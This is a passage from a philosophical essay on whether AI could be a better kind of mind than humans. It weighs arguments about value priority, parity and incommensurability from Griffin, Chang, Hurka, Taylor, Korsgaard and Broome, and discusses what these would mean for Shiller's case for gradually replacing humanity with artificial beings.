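A successionist could avoid arguing about the size of the lead by claiming that cognition has priority. In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin described two kinds of priority, trumping and discontinuity. One value trumps another if any amount of it, "no matter how small" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), is more valuable than any amount of the other. Discontinuity is weaker and requires only that enough of one value outranks any amount of the other.

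Griffin lists both as kinds of incommensurability, but neither leaves any doubt about which value outranks the other, as an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. A successionist who used either would be ranking minds in the ordinary sense.

If cognition trumped everything else, a mind with 6 for cognition and zero for the rest would be better than the human in the example, who has 5 for cognition. The same rule would apply between people, but few successionists would want to say that a man who was slightly better at logic than his sister had the better mind, even if he had never cared about anyone and she was a devoted friend and a gifted painter.

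Discontinuity is easier to believe, and Griffin thinks it occurs. He finds it plausible that fifty years of life with close relationships, real accomplishments and great beauty outrank any number of years that are barely worth living. A successionist could similarly claim that enough understanding outranks any amount of friendship. This favours AI only if machines have enough understanding and humans don't. If Einstein had enough, the best human minds reach the threshold too. If the threshold is above everything humans have ever understood, the successionist needs to explain why understanding becomes so much more important at that point.

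A defender of friendship can make the same move. In Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship with a woman called Eve. That person might refuse because friendship outranks any amount of luxury. The defender could go further and claim that enough friendship outranks any amount of cognition, so that a machine that scores 3 for friendship would never overtake us by proving theorems. This claim is much bolder, because cognition includes understanding, which is not a luxury.

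The two claims can't both be true. If understanding has priority, a mind with enough understanding and no friendship is better than one with enough friendship and no understanding, but if friendship has priority, the second mind is better. Each side therefore needs a reason for its ordering, and perhaps neither excellence has priority.

Claims of priority also face an argument by small steps. Griffin starts with fifty years of enjoying the best Rembrandts, Vermeers and de Hoochs. Fifty-five years without those painters, but with the rest of the Dutch School, might be better. Sixty years with slightly lesser art might be better again. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, a long enough life of enjoying kitsch will be better than the fifty years with Rembrandt. The same argument works for minds. If we take away a little of the human's friendship and add a great deal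 of cognition, the result may look like a better mind. After enough steps, a mind with hardly any friendship and enormous cognition ranks above the one we started with.

Griffin would reject some step in the series. He thinks that at some stage people have lost the appreciation of beauty and are left with a different kind of pleasure, though he doesn't expect a sharp boundary. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Qizilbash argues that the boundary is vague, like the one between a heap and a few grains of sand. He also discusses a proposal by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve that lets us accept every step, because the losses might shrink as the series goes on. If friendship falls from 9 to 8, then to 7.5, then to 7.25, and so on, it never drops below 7, so the series never reaches a friendless machine. This works only if value has the right mathematical form. A successionist who gave priority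 to understanding could also use it against a series that traded small amounts of understanding for more and more friendship.

### Well-rounded and concentrated minds

Perfectionists often have to compare a life devoted to one excellence with a life that includes several. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes a "balancing" view from his book *Perfectionism* (1993). On this view, when you have less of one good than another, gains in the one you have less of count for more. If you've had much more pleasure than knowledge, a little extra knowledge improves your life more than a large increase in pleasure.

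Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* presents this idea with indifference graphs, which economists use to show combinations of goods that a person would rank equally. A successionist can fairly point out that such graphs also let us rank lives that contain different mixes of goods. If a life with less art and more knowledge can be better than another, then the fact that humans and machines each have strengths and weaknesses does not by itself stop us from ranking them.

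Some of Hurka's comparisons might favour machines. He thinks physical perfection is worth less than theoretical or practical rationality, so the human lead in embodied skill would count for less. He regards theoretical and practical rationality as roughly equal in value. Chang suspects that this "rough equality" resembles Parfit's imprecise equality, in which two things can be close in value although no exact comparison is possible. Perfectionists can therefore rank minds with clearly unequal mixtures of perfections while leaving closer ones unranked.

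Balance helps the human in the invented example. We can model this simply by adding the square roots of the scores, so that each further point in a respect adds less than the last, though Hurka's view does not require this formula. The human's total is then about 10.7 and the original machine's about 9.8. To overtake the human, the machine needs a cognition score above about 17, compared with 14 if we just add the scores. At a cognition score of 100, the machine already leads with a total of about 16.6, though an extra point of friendship would add more than five times as much to its total as an extra point of cognition. Even with a friendship score of zero, it would lead once its cognition score passed 34.

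Hurka accepts that balancing still allows, in theory, a life with vast amounts of knowledge and no pleasure to be ideal. Balancing means that a one-sided mind needs a larger lead in its strongest excellence to be better overall, but it can still be better. To rule that out, a defender of humanity would have to limit how much one excellence can contribute or require at least some of each.

Hurka treats balance as an ideal, but after weighing its practical benefits and drawbacks, he concludes that most people do best with moderate specialisation. Someone who divides her time between the cello, mathematics and running may not get far in any of them, largely because she has one body and limited time. If a machine could send one copy of itself to study mathematics and another to learn the cello, and then combine what they had learned, it might give up much less by being well-rounded.

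It also matters whether we are comparing individuals or groups. No single person runs like Bolt, plays table tennis like Hirano and composes like Mozart, but humanity includes people who do each of these things. A group of narrow machines could be just as well-rounded, even if no single machine in it were.

### An AI with every human excellence and more

Suppose a later machine scores 9 for embodied skill, 10 for friendship, 8 for art and 100 for cognition. This machine dominates the human, so premise 2 is false if those are the only respects that count.

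A machine that has friends and makes art would not dominate us if its art were only on a par with ours. But it could also learn to make our kind of art better than we do.

A lasting answer requires an excellence that humans can have and no machine could, however it is built. The excellence must also be worth having for its own sake and must make whoever has it a better mind. Having human parents meets only the first condition.

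Courage in the face of death seems more promising. A machine with a backup risks little by going into a burning building where a firefighter could die. But engineers could build a machine with no backup, muscles that tire and a memory that fades. If it could care about its own life and the lives of others, it might be brave in the same way as the firefighter.

Some excellences belong to particular people. No machine can be the father whose son died or the friend who has known you since school, but almost no human can be either, so these excellences can't show that humans in general are better minds. Humans share a more general ability to grieve for a child or keep a friend for decades, but a machine that could care might have it too.

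A better candidate is an excellence that depends on having limits. Someone who sees immediately why a theorem is true can't also come to understand it through a year of struggle. If struggling successfully is an excellence, as Bradford thinks, no mind can have both excellences for the same theorem. A machine without our limits could have more understanding, more patience and a better memory than us, and still lack whatever is excellent about living well within those limits.

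The successionist could propose building some machines with limits and others without. AI as a whole would then have both kinds of excellence, although no single machine would. But a machine with a mortal body, a slow childhood and only one life would have our excellences because it was so much like us. The claim that AI is a better kind of mind would then depend partly on machines whose minds hardly differed in kind from ours.

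Some perfectionists could exclude machines by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a view that identifies the human good with the development of human nature, which some people can do through art and others through theoretical study. A machine has no human nature to develop, so it doesn't have this good however well it paints. But if we extend the view to machines, they might have a good of their own in developing their own nature, and humans would be excluded from it in the same way.

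There may be other excellences that only machines can have. Two copies of an AI that had lived apart for a year might merge their memories and understand both lives from the inside. A machine might grasp a ten-million-step proof all at once, as a musician hears a chord. These abilities might be as worthwhile as anything that depends on human limits, and the fact that no human has had them is no reason to dismiss them as mere conveniences.

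If each side has an excellence that the other cannot share, neither dominates. But this may not help humans much. Suppose the machine scores 9, 10, 8 and 10 in the four original respects, and we add an excellence that only humans can have, in which the human scores 10 and the machine 0. If the original four share the remaining weight equally, the human leads only when the new excellence has more than a sixth of the total weight. Now add an excellence that only machines can have, with the scores reversed. If it has the same weight as the human one, the two cancel out, and the machine leads because it is better in all the original respects. To keep humans from falling behind, a defender would have to argue that the human excellence may count for more than the machine's, and each side would be arguing about an excellence it has never had.

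## Whether the same argument would forbid rankings we accept

If minds with different strengths could never be ranked, we couldn't say that a person has a better mind than a mosquito, because mosquitoes are better at finding people in the dark. An argument with that result would rule out rankings we accept. Critics can raise this objection by comparing intelligence with size or by asking how humans rank against other animals.

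### Smarter and larger

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that there is no ladder of intelligence. If there were, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas from least to most intelligent, and he knows of no evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, but it is less capable in other ways. Calculators and search engines also outperform us at some kinds of thinking. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

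Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, about three weeks before his essay came out. The paper, dated 1 April, gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In one, they ask whether "human-level largeness" means height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The argument is that there are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines haven't chosen one. Any future machine will therefore be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, so the prediction has no clear meaning.

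A cruise ship is larger than a person, so this reasoning must be wrong. The ship is taller, longer and heavier, and has more volume. Any odd formula that ranks it below a person is irrelevant to size. One thing can also be larger than another even if it scores lower on a measure that is relevant. A weather balloon two metres across has about sixty times the volume of a person but may weigh only a kilogram. Most people would still call it larger, because volume matters much more to size than weight does.

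Some comparisons of size are hard, though. A garden hose that is thirty metres long and two centimetres thick is far longer than a person but has only about a seventh of the volume. It isn't clear which is larger, and another ten centimetres of hose wouldn't settle it. "Larger" leaves some pairs unranked, as de Piles's marks do, but the ship is still larger than its passengers. Kelly's list of animals may show that "smarter" works in the same way, but it doesn't show whether a future AI would be smarter than us, as the ship is larger than its passengers, or whether we and the AI would be unranked, like the person and the hose.

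### What survives the parody

Kelly also argues from engineering. Designers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does a bit of everything will do none of it very well, like a Swiss army knife. He expects AIs to beat us in many dimensions but thinks no single AI will be better than us at everything we do. None of the seven mock proofs concerns trade-offs, so the parody doesn't address this argument. But the argument shows only that an all-round machine would lose to specialised machines. The all-round machine could still beat us, just as the blade of a Swiss army knife can cut better than a flint. Trade-offs also matter less when resources grow, and engineers can give a machine more memory without removing anything else.

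Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, agrees with Kelly that human intelligence isn't general but draws the opposite conclusion. He defines a truly general AI as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn. Its abilities would include all of ours, whereas ours don't include those of all other animals, since we can't learn to speak animal "languages", just as animals can't learn chess. If engineers built such an AI, Kelly's prediction would probably be wrong. But the definition doesn't show that they can build one, and an AI that could learn any task might still lack whatever is excellent about a friend.

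Another mock proof is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. That is true, but a crane driver doesn't become larger than the crane by sitting in it. Likewise, if people working with AI did better than AI alone, it wouldn't follow that people were as good as AI. A person and an AI together might not even do better than the AI alone. Yampolskiy expects a human partner to add nothing to a sufficiently general AI and to become a bottleneck.

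Garfinkel and colleagues also describe a "hard problem" of largeness. Machines might take up as much space as we do, but they could never be large in the sense in which someone is "larger than life". The parody mocks people who fall back on a mysterious "real" intelligence whenever machines pass the ordinary tests. It doesn't undermine the claim that a companion that cares about nobody isn't a friend. Being "larger than life" has nothing to do with size, whereas caring is central to friendship, and people expected it of their friends long before anyone built a chatbot.

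### What a pluralist has to add

A pluralist about excellence thinks minds can be excellent in several basic ways. Given the parody, a pluralist who wants to deny that AI is better has to explain how minds differ from sizes.

One difference is that geometry connects the measures of size. If a sculptor doubles the height of a statue and keeps its shape, its surface area becomes four times as great and its volume eight times. So things much taller than us tend to be heavier than us too. No comparable law connects proving theorems with caring about friends, so a machine could get far ahead of us in one and stay behind in the other.

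This helps explain why AI might fail to dominate us, but the weather balloon is larger than us without dominating us. The pluralist therefore also needs a reason why the respects can't be traded off in AI's favour. The pluralist need only claim that the correct standards allow at least one weighting that doesn't put AI ahead. Claiming that the respects can't be traded off at all would go too far, because someone who was a slightly worse friend than her brother, but far better at everything else, could then never have the better mind.

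One reason to believe this is that no purpose determines how much each quality counts. When we compare sizes, we usually have a particular purpose. A removal firm cares about volume, and an engineer checking whether a floor will hold cares about weight. An employer choosing between a person and a machine also has a purpose. But the successionist ranks minds as minds, apart from any job they might do.

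Agreeing on a definition won't fix the weights either. If everyone agreed to measure size by volume alone, nobody would still wonder whether the hose was larger, but Chang's argument about stipulation suggests that people would still wonder which mind was better after a committee had set a weight for friendship. These points make it plausible that several weightings are admissible, but they don't prove it, because there might be one correct weighting that no purpose or agreement reveals.

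### Cheetahs, eagles and human standards

Most people who deny that AI could be a better kind of mind than ours still think that ours is better than an eagle's. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor (1981) challenged such rankings in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*. Cheetahs run faster than we do and eagles see farther. Taylor thinks that if we treat reason as more important than speed or eyesight, we are judging other species by what matters in a human life. In *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Anderson (1993) reports that Taylor asked whether rational thought is superior to being able to see a mouse at two hundred yards. For an eagle it isn't, since an eagle that could reason but couldn't find mice would starve.

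Schmidtz's *Are All Species Equal?* sets out the three beliefs that Taylor's wider case starts from: humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things, all species depend on one another, and every organism is an individual pursuing its own good in its own way. Taylor doesn't claim these beliefs strictly entail anything about superiority, but he thinks anyone who holds them will find it unreasonable to call humans superior. He then infers that all living things have the same inherent worth, on the grounds that nobody has shown any species to be higher or lower than another.

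That inference relies on something like trichotomy. Schmidtz points out that we could agree that humans aren't superior but conclude that humans and other species can't be compared. They could also be on a par, in Chang's sense. Or we might fail to show that one species ranks higher only because we don't know enough. Taylor could therefore be right to reject human superiority but wrong to conclude that all species are equal.

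Inherent worth, in Taylor's sense, concerns how much respect a living thing is due, not how excellent its mind is. Two sisters can deserve equal concern even if one has a much better mind. Taylor's egalitarian conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the belief that human minds are better than eagles' minds. But his complaint about human standards does count against that belief, because anyone who holds it has to say which standards they are using.

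Taylor doesn't treat all goods alike in practice. Anderson notes that Taylor sometimes lets people harm wildlife for the sake of a high level of culture, which could mean destroying a prairie dog town to build a library. Schmidtz partly defends him by arguing that someone who kills a bear or an enemy soldier to save her own life need not regard either as inferior. But the prairie dogs aren't threatening anyone's life, so it is hard to justify the library without giving human culture some special weight.

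A defender of humanity who counts embodied skill when comparing people with machines should also count it when comparing people with cheetahs. The defender could reply that only the mind's part in running matters, such as judging pace or sticking to a training plan, and that the cheetah's legs are irrelevant. But then Bolt's legs are irrelevant too, and part of the human lead over machines disappears.

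### Ranking by range

Louis Lombardi tried to justify a ranking without simply favouring our own species. As Anderson reconstructs it, his argument runs as follows.

1. Animals and plants are different types of living things.
2. What distinguishes these types is the range of their capacities.
3. The greater the range of a being's capacities, the greater its inherent worth.
4. The human range of capacities is wider than that of any animal or plant.
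5. So humans have greater inherent worth than animals and plants.

Taylor (1984), in *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?*, replied that Lombardi had given no reason to believe the conclusion. According to Anderson, Taylor accepts every premise except the third. In Taylor's view, an organism has worth because its capacities work together so that it has a good of its own to pursue. Daisies meet this condition as fully as humans do, even though humans have more capacities.

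Ranking by range also requires some way of counting capacities. Anderson sees that every organism has endlessly many if we describe them finely enough, and that a flying fish seems to outrank a herring because it has one more capacity. He answers that only some capacities bring a good that counts. Following Aristotle, he groups these goods into three levels. Plants, animals and humans all share life and health. Many animals also have perception, satisfied desires and bodily pleasure. Humans, and perhaps some other animals, have knowledge, art and moral virtue as well. Anderson calls Socrates "the Swine-Plus" because he has every sort of good that a pig has and more, so ranking him higher doesn't depend on philosophy being finer than wallowing in mud.

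This resembles dominance, except that it ignores differences of degree. Pigs have a better sense of smell than Socrates had, which would be enough to block dominance if smell counted separately. Schmidtz gives some support to treating such differences as less important, since he thinks chimpanzees and cheetahs differ in speed only by degree, whereas a chimpanzee, which can feel, differs in kind from a tree, which can't. But Anderson's formal definition goes further than his example of Socrates and the pig, which supports only ranking by inclusion. The definition ranks species by how many goods they have, so a species with three goods would outrank one with two, even if they had no goods in common.

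A chatbot doesn't eat or grow, and there is little reason to think it enjoys bodily pleasure. If it has any cognitive goods, humans have goods of the same sort, along with the goods of animals and plants. A human would therefore be the machine-plus under the inclusion standard, however many theorems the machine proved. A successionist could fairly object that a difference of degree in cognitive goods can become too large to ignore. A future machine might also meet Anderson's standard and be the human-plus, if it had a living, feeling body, our kinds of cognitive goods, and some further good such as merging its memories with another's.

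### Good for whom?

In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard (2022) rejects ranking creatures by importance. She holds that value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone and whatever is important must be important to someone. If a farmer says that people are more important than cows, Korsgaard asks to whom. People are presumably more important to the farmer, but the cow's calf is more important to the cow. On her account, there is no further point of view from which to rank the farmer and the cow.

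This doesn't make all value a matter of opinion. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard allows that something could be good absolutely if it were good from every point of view. To show that humans matter more in this absolute sense, we would have to show that human good matters more even from a cow's point of view. She thinks this could be plausible only if human good were the purpose of the whole world.

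She also denies that human lives are better than the lives of other animals. Music and science are good for us because we can appreciate them, so a dog that can't appreciate a string quartet is no worse off for never hearing one. Having a moral nature doesn't make us superior either, because moral standards don't apply to the dog, much as Raz's standards for sonatas don't apply to novels.

We can extend Korsgaard's view to machines. Sharpening is good for a knife only in the sense that it helps it cut, because a knife has no point of view. If an AI has no point of view either, nothing can be good for it in the sense that matters morally, and its proofs are good only for those who use or enjoy them. If it does have one, its delight in ten-million-step proofs may be good for it, but we are no worse off for lacking that delight. Either way, the AI doesn't matter more than we do. Korsgaard also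 rejects adding up goods across different creatures, so a successionist couldn't appeal to the total bliss machines would enjoy.

A defender of humanity who adopts this view has to apply it to human goods too. Friendship and dancing are good for creatures like us, but a machine whose nature has no place for them would be no worse off without them. Neither our lives nor the AI's would then be better than the other's. Korsgaard's argument is also weaker against ranking minds by excellence than against ranking them by importance. She accepts that we can judge a knife or a teacher by how well they perform their function. A successionist who could name a function that all minds share might still argue that AI performs it better.

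Most people would save a drowning child before a drowning mouse. Korsgaard tries to explain this without ranking the two by importance. She suggests that selves can be more or less unified, and that some good things may be better, and some bad things worse, for an animal with a more unified self. The child may therefore have more at stake. But if an AI had a point of view, a flawless memory and plans that lasted for centuries, its self might be more unified than the child's, and it might then have more at stake than the child.

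The philosopher Jonathan Birch and two researchers on animal minds, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, argued in 2020 that no single scale ranks animals by how conscious they are. If one animal sees its surroundings in more detail but another remembers more from day to day, neither is simply more conscious than the other. A successionist who claims that AI would have a deeper mind than ours would therefore have to say in which dimension it would be deeper. But this argument has the same limit as Kelly's, because one animal could still rank below another in every dimension.

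### The dilemma and the ways out

If we say that humans have better minds than eagles because our minds have greater range or depth, we accept a standard that could also rank AI above us. An AI might one day exceed us in both, and it would then have the better mind. We could avoid this by denying that any such standard exists and saying that eagles and humans are each excellent in their own way. But then we could no longer rank our own minds above those of eagles or mosquitoes.

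It doesn't help to say that we outrank eagles only by human standards. Monsó (2018), in *Humans are superior — by human standards*, thinks this is the only plausible sense in which humans are superior to other animals. But AI may do better by human standards than by any others. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform. Developers train and test AI systems on such tasks, but nobody has bred eagles to do them.

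French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, proposes ranking species by how vulnerable and needy they are, without claiming that any of them is superior. Such a ranking might favour humans over an AI with a backup. Schmidtz objects that if vulnerability means having more to lose, a millionaire is more vulnerable than a pauper. He adds that losing a complex capacity matters only if the capacity itself matters. French's proposal therefore depends on a ranking of capacities, and it is at best a guide to whom we should protect, not to whose mind is better.

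A standard of range or depth that puts humans above eagles might also, awkwardly, put a Nobel prizewinner above everyone who struggles with fractions. Schmidtz thinks a believer in human superiority can avoid this by comparing types. We could respect humanity for its characteristic rationality without ranking individual people. But a successionist could compare types too, and say that AI outranks humanity.

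The best way out is to say that a standard can rank some pairs without ranking them all. An imaginary eagle might score 9 for embodied skill, 2 for friendship, 0 for art and 2 for cognition, where the human scores 8, 9, 7 and 5. The eagle leads in embodied skill, so the human doesn't dominate it. If embodied skill has weight v and the other three respects share the rest equally, the human scores 7 + v overall and the eagle about 1.3 + 7.7v. The eagle therefore leads only when embodied skill has more than 85% of the weight, and hardly anyone would give it that much in judging a mind. But the original machine overtakes the human once cognition has more than 37.5% of the weight, and sensible people could disagree about whether it should have that much. The same standards can therefore rank the human above the eagle and leave the human and the machine unranked.

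Taylor would object that humans chose the four respects. We can add sharpness of perception, with 10 for the eagle and 4 for the human, and let the original four share the remaining weight equally. The eagle then leads if perception has more than 40% of the weight. The human lead is less secure but still possible, and anyone defending it has to argue that perception makes up less than 40% of what makes a mind excellent, though a human lead over a mosquito would be easier to defend.

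This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a machine with a large enough lead in cognition could still rank above us, unless further gains stopped adding value. To rule this out in advance, a defender of humanity would have to explain why our lead over the mosquito is enough to rank us above it, while no machine's lead over us could ever be enough.

Other philosophers accept the ranking but deny that much follows from it. Ng (2019), in *Human superiority is obvious but does not justify cruelty*, thinks humans are plainly superior to other animals in general. Paez (2019), in *Humans may be unique and superior — and that is irrelevant*, grants that many humans have superior abilities but thinks sentience is enough to give an animal a claim on us. Ball and Sachs (2019), in *Scepticism about moral superiority*, doubt that intellectual superiority can establish moral superiority. Someone who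 agrees with them could accept that AI might become the better mind but deny that it would matter more than we do.

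## What parity would mean for replacing humans with AI

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller bases his case for replacing humanity on the claim that artificial beings could have better lives than ours. His case doesn't require AI to have the better mind.

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, happiness and the ability to love.
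2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. So we will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than human lives and use resources more efficiently.
4. If we can make future generations much better off by giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who comes to exist.
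5. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So, once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and devote our resources to them.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. He calls the fourth the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it by comparing it with a principle about harm. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet, even if the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed otherwise. Those people would not have been better off if we had acted differently, so the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. Shiller infers that we have a matching reason to choose the higher level. He adds that most policies with distant effects do both good and harm, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

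His fifth step excludes force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't call it a duty and wouldn't bar anyone from having children.

Step 3 of Shiller's argument requires artificial lives to be better than human ones. If they were only on a par with human lives, creating them would not greatly improve anyone's well-being, and step 4 would give us no reason to do it unless their greater numbers counted. But parity between minds doesn't contradict any of his steps. A list of things that today's machines do badly doesn't either, since step 1 lets designers give artificial beings friendship and art. Shiller grants that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but he replies that designers could choose the obstacles, and that parents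 don't teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later. He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if the human lifespan happened to be the best one.

### From minds to lives and futures

Suppose a woman and a conscious machine are on a par as minds. She lives for 80 years and has painful arthritis for the last 20, while the machine enjoys 500 years without pain. Most people would say that the machine's life goes better. If it spent those centuries in distress that its makers never noticed, they would say that hers does. A perfectionist can reply that exercising excellences is part of a good life. If so, parity removes one reason for ranking the machine's life higher, but its length and freedom from pain are still reasons to do so.

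The number of lives also matters when we compare whole futures. Suppose a human life has a value of 1 and admissible weightings give a machine life any value from 0.8 to 1.2, so that the two lives are on a par. If a future is as good as the total value of the lives in it, a human future and a machine future with equally many lives are unranked. But if the same land and energy can support more than five machines for every four people, the machine future is better on every weighting. If they can support fewer than five machines for every six people, the human future is better on every weighting. If Shiller is right about resources, replacement could therefore be better even if no machine had a better life than ours.

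But adding up lives is controversial. Someone who judges a future by how good its average life is would leave the two futures unranked, no matter how many machines there were. Duration could also favour either side, because a machine civilisation might outlast ours by a billion years or destroy itself within a century.

If humans and AI have different excellences, that might be a reason to keep humans for the sake of variety. Shiller considers a similar objection to replacing humans and answers that designers could make artificial beings far more varied than people, who share most of their physiology and psychology. He adds that if variety did require some humans, a few small communities would be enough. Variety therefore doesn't justify keeping billions of people.

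### Who could commit humanity?

Suppose a human future and a machine future are on a par, after taking account of numbers, suffering and duration. Then neither supporters nor opponents of replacement can argue that the future they prefer is better. If nothing else mattered, we could rationally choose either future, and if Boot is right, that would also be true of incomparable futures. Parity doesn't refute the form of successionism that holds only that replacement would be acceptable.

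In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons to explain how someone can choose between options that are on a par. "Given" reasons come from facts outside our will. When given reasons are on a par, she thinks we can create a "will-based" reason by putting our will behind some feature of one option. A graduate torn between law and philosophy might commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so have more reason to choose it. She could instead drift into law because it is safe or would please her parents, which Chang thinks is also rational. Given reasons limit what we can will, so nobody can create a good reason for murder by committing to it.

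It is hard to see how humanity could commit itself in Chang's sense. Her commitments are acts of one person's will and, unlike promises, don't depend on anyone else's recognition. If the head of an AI company commits herself to a machine future, she may gain a reason to build it, but her commitment doesn't give a fisherman in Ghana a reason to do so. Sutton's point that no organization gives humanity a single point of view is therefore a problem for anyone who wants humanity to commit itself. Governments could sign a treaty, but a treaty is more like a promise, and future generations could not take part in it.

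The two commitments also differ in what they require of other people. Parents who commit themselves to a human future can have children while their neighbours build machines, but full replacement can succeed only if everyone eventually stops having children. A successionist can reply that human families use resources that could have supported artificial beings. But the people who would have to stop having children already exist and have commitments of their own, whereas those artificial beings do not.

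Humanity might also drift into replacement. Companies could hand one job after another to AI, and governments one decision after another, while birth rates fell. The people Chang describes as drifting into careers still choose those careers intentionally, even if half-heartedly. If nobody ever chose to replace humans, her defence of drifting would not apply.

### Two acceptable steps to a worse future

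Choices that are each permissible can add up to a loss, as with the lawyer who took up the clarinet. Here are three futures with invented scores for friendship and scientific discovery. Suppose discovery may have anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight.

| Future | Friendship | Discovery | Overall with 40% on discovery | Overall with 60% on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing human | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
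| Machine | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Diminished human | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The machine future is on a par with both human futures, but the flourishing human future is better than the diminished one on every weighting. Suppose that in 2100 people choose the machine future, close their universities and have fewer children. In 2150 their grandchildren decide to rebuild human society, but they can manage only the diminished version. Each generation chose something on a par with what it gave up, yet humanity ends up with a worse future than the one it started with.

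One fix is to use the same weighting for both moves. The first move requires discovery to have at least 6/11 of the weight (about 55%), and the second requires it to have at most 5/11 (about 45%), so no single weighting permits both. But if both generations weigh the goods in admissible ways, it isn't clear why the later one should use its grandparents' weights.

Decision theorists have also proposed "resolute choice", which means adopting a plan and sticking to it. A resolute chooser treats her past decisions as binding, so nobody can lead her through a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Chang's commitments don't offer this protection, because a person can undo a commitment the moment after making it. A resolute humanity would have to finish the plan it adopted in 2100 even if everyone alive in 2150 disliked it.

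A weaker rule forbids only choosing something worse than an option we have already turned down. It would stop the grandchildren from choosing the diminished human future because their grandparents gave up a better one, even though the better one is no longer available. A newcomer who knew nothing about 2100 could permissibly choose either of the remaining futures, and it seems harsh to deny the grandchildren the same choice because of a decision they didn't make.

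The people of 2100 could avoid this difficulty by looking ahead. Suppose they think there is a probability p that their grandchildren will turn back, and they judge the first move by its average result. With 60% of the weight on discovery, the move scores 7.2 − 1.6p, while the flourishing human future scores 6.6. If p is more than 0.375, staying human scores higher on every admissible weighting, which gives them a reason not to make the first move even though the machine future is on a par with their own.

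Complete extinction would prevent the second move unless machines recreated us. It would also prevent us from correcting our mistake if we were wrong to think the two futures were on a par. If we wait, we can still choose the machine future later. Shiller can object that every century of delay deprives artificial beings of a century of excellent lives, but this objection is strong only if their future is better than ours.

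### Neutrality that swallows gains and losses

Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, unless the person's life would be terrible or perhaps superb. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." This neutrality can't mean that the world is equally good with or without the person. If a world where Ann has a fairly good life and a world where she has a better one were both exactly as good as a world without her, they would be as good as each other. But the second is better for Ann and no worse for anyone else.

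So someone who believes in a range of neutral lives has to say that worlds with and without Ann are incommensurable, or on a par. Broome thinks this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose any life with a well-being score from 3 to 8 is a neutral addition, and compare three worlds:

- In world A, Ben has 8 and Ann doesn't exist.
- In world B, Ben has 8 and Ann has 4.
- In world C, Ben has 6 and Ann has 7.

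World B is not worse than A, because adding Ann is neutral. World C is better than B, because Ann gains more than Ben loses and the two lives are more equal. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Ben is worse off and Ann exists. Ann's existence was meant to be neutral, yet it has cancelled out the harm to Ben. In other examples, a neutral addition cancels out a benefit.

Broome applies this to global warming. He expects it to kill tens of millions of people, and probably to change the number of people who ever live by even more. If population changes are neutral in this greedy way, global warming may not be bad overall. He finds this conclusion absurd and rejects the neutral range.

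Replacing humanity would be a far larger change in population. On the earlier values, a future with ten billion machines is worth as much as 8 to 12 billion human lives, depending on the weighting, so it is unranked against a future with ten billion humans. If the handover goes wrong and destroys as much value as a billion human lives, the machine future is worth 7 to 11 billion, and the two futures remain unranked. The same is true for any loss smaller than two billion lives' worth, and for any improvement to the human future smaller than that.

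These losses would still matter. A machine future without the disaster is better than the same future with it, so anyone planning the handover should try to prevent the disaster. But the disaster doesn't make the human future better than the machine one, although a defender of humanity would surely want it to count against replacement.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is acceptable. On his account of permissible preferences, it may be permissible to prefer either of two very different populations even if one involves a small harm. This reply seems less attractive when the harm is as large as a billion lives. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks one account of parity can answer Broome's complaint that the neutral range is too wide. A narrower range would cancel out less harm.

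Broome himself concludes that there is at most one neutral level of well-being. If he is right, we should expect that, for most pairs of futures with different populations, one is better than the other. Parity would rarely protect the human future, and the successionist and the defender of humanity would have to argue about which future was better.

Broome allows that part of the original intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child but do nothing wrong by not having one. If humanity likewise has no responsibility to improve the world by adding to its population, Shiller's fourth step is much weaker. But then we might also have no responsibility to keep humanity going.

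### Keeping what already exists

A village might want to keep its crooked medieval chapel even if an architect offered to replace it with a finer one. G. A. Cohen (2011), a Marxist political philosopher at Oxford, defends this sort of attitude in *Rescuing conservatism*. He argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, as with a grandmother's ring. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit our purposes.

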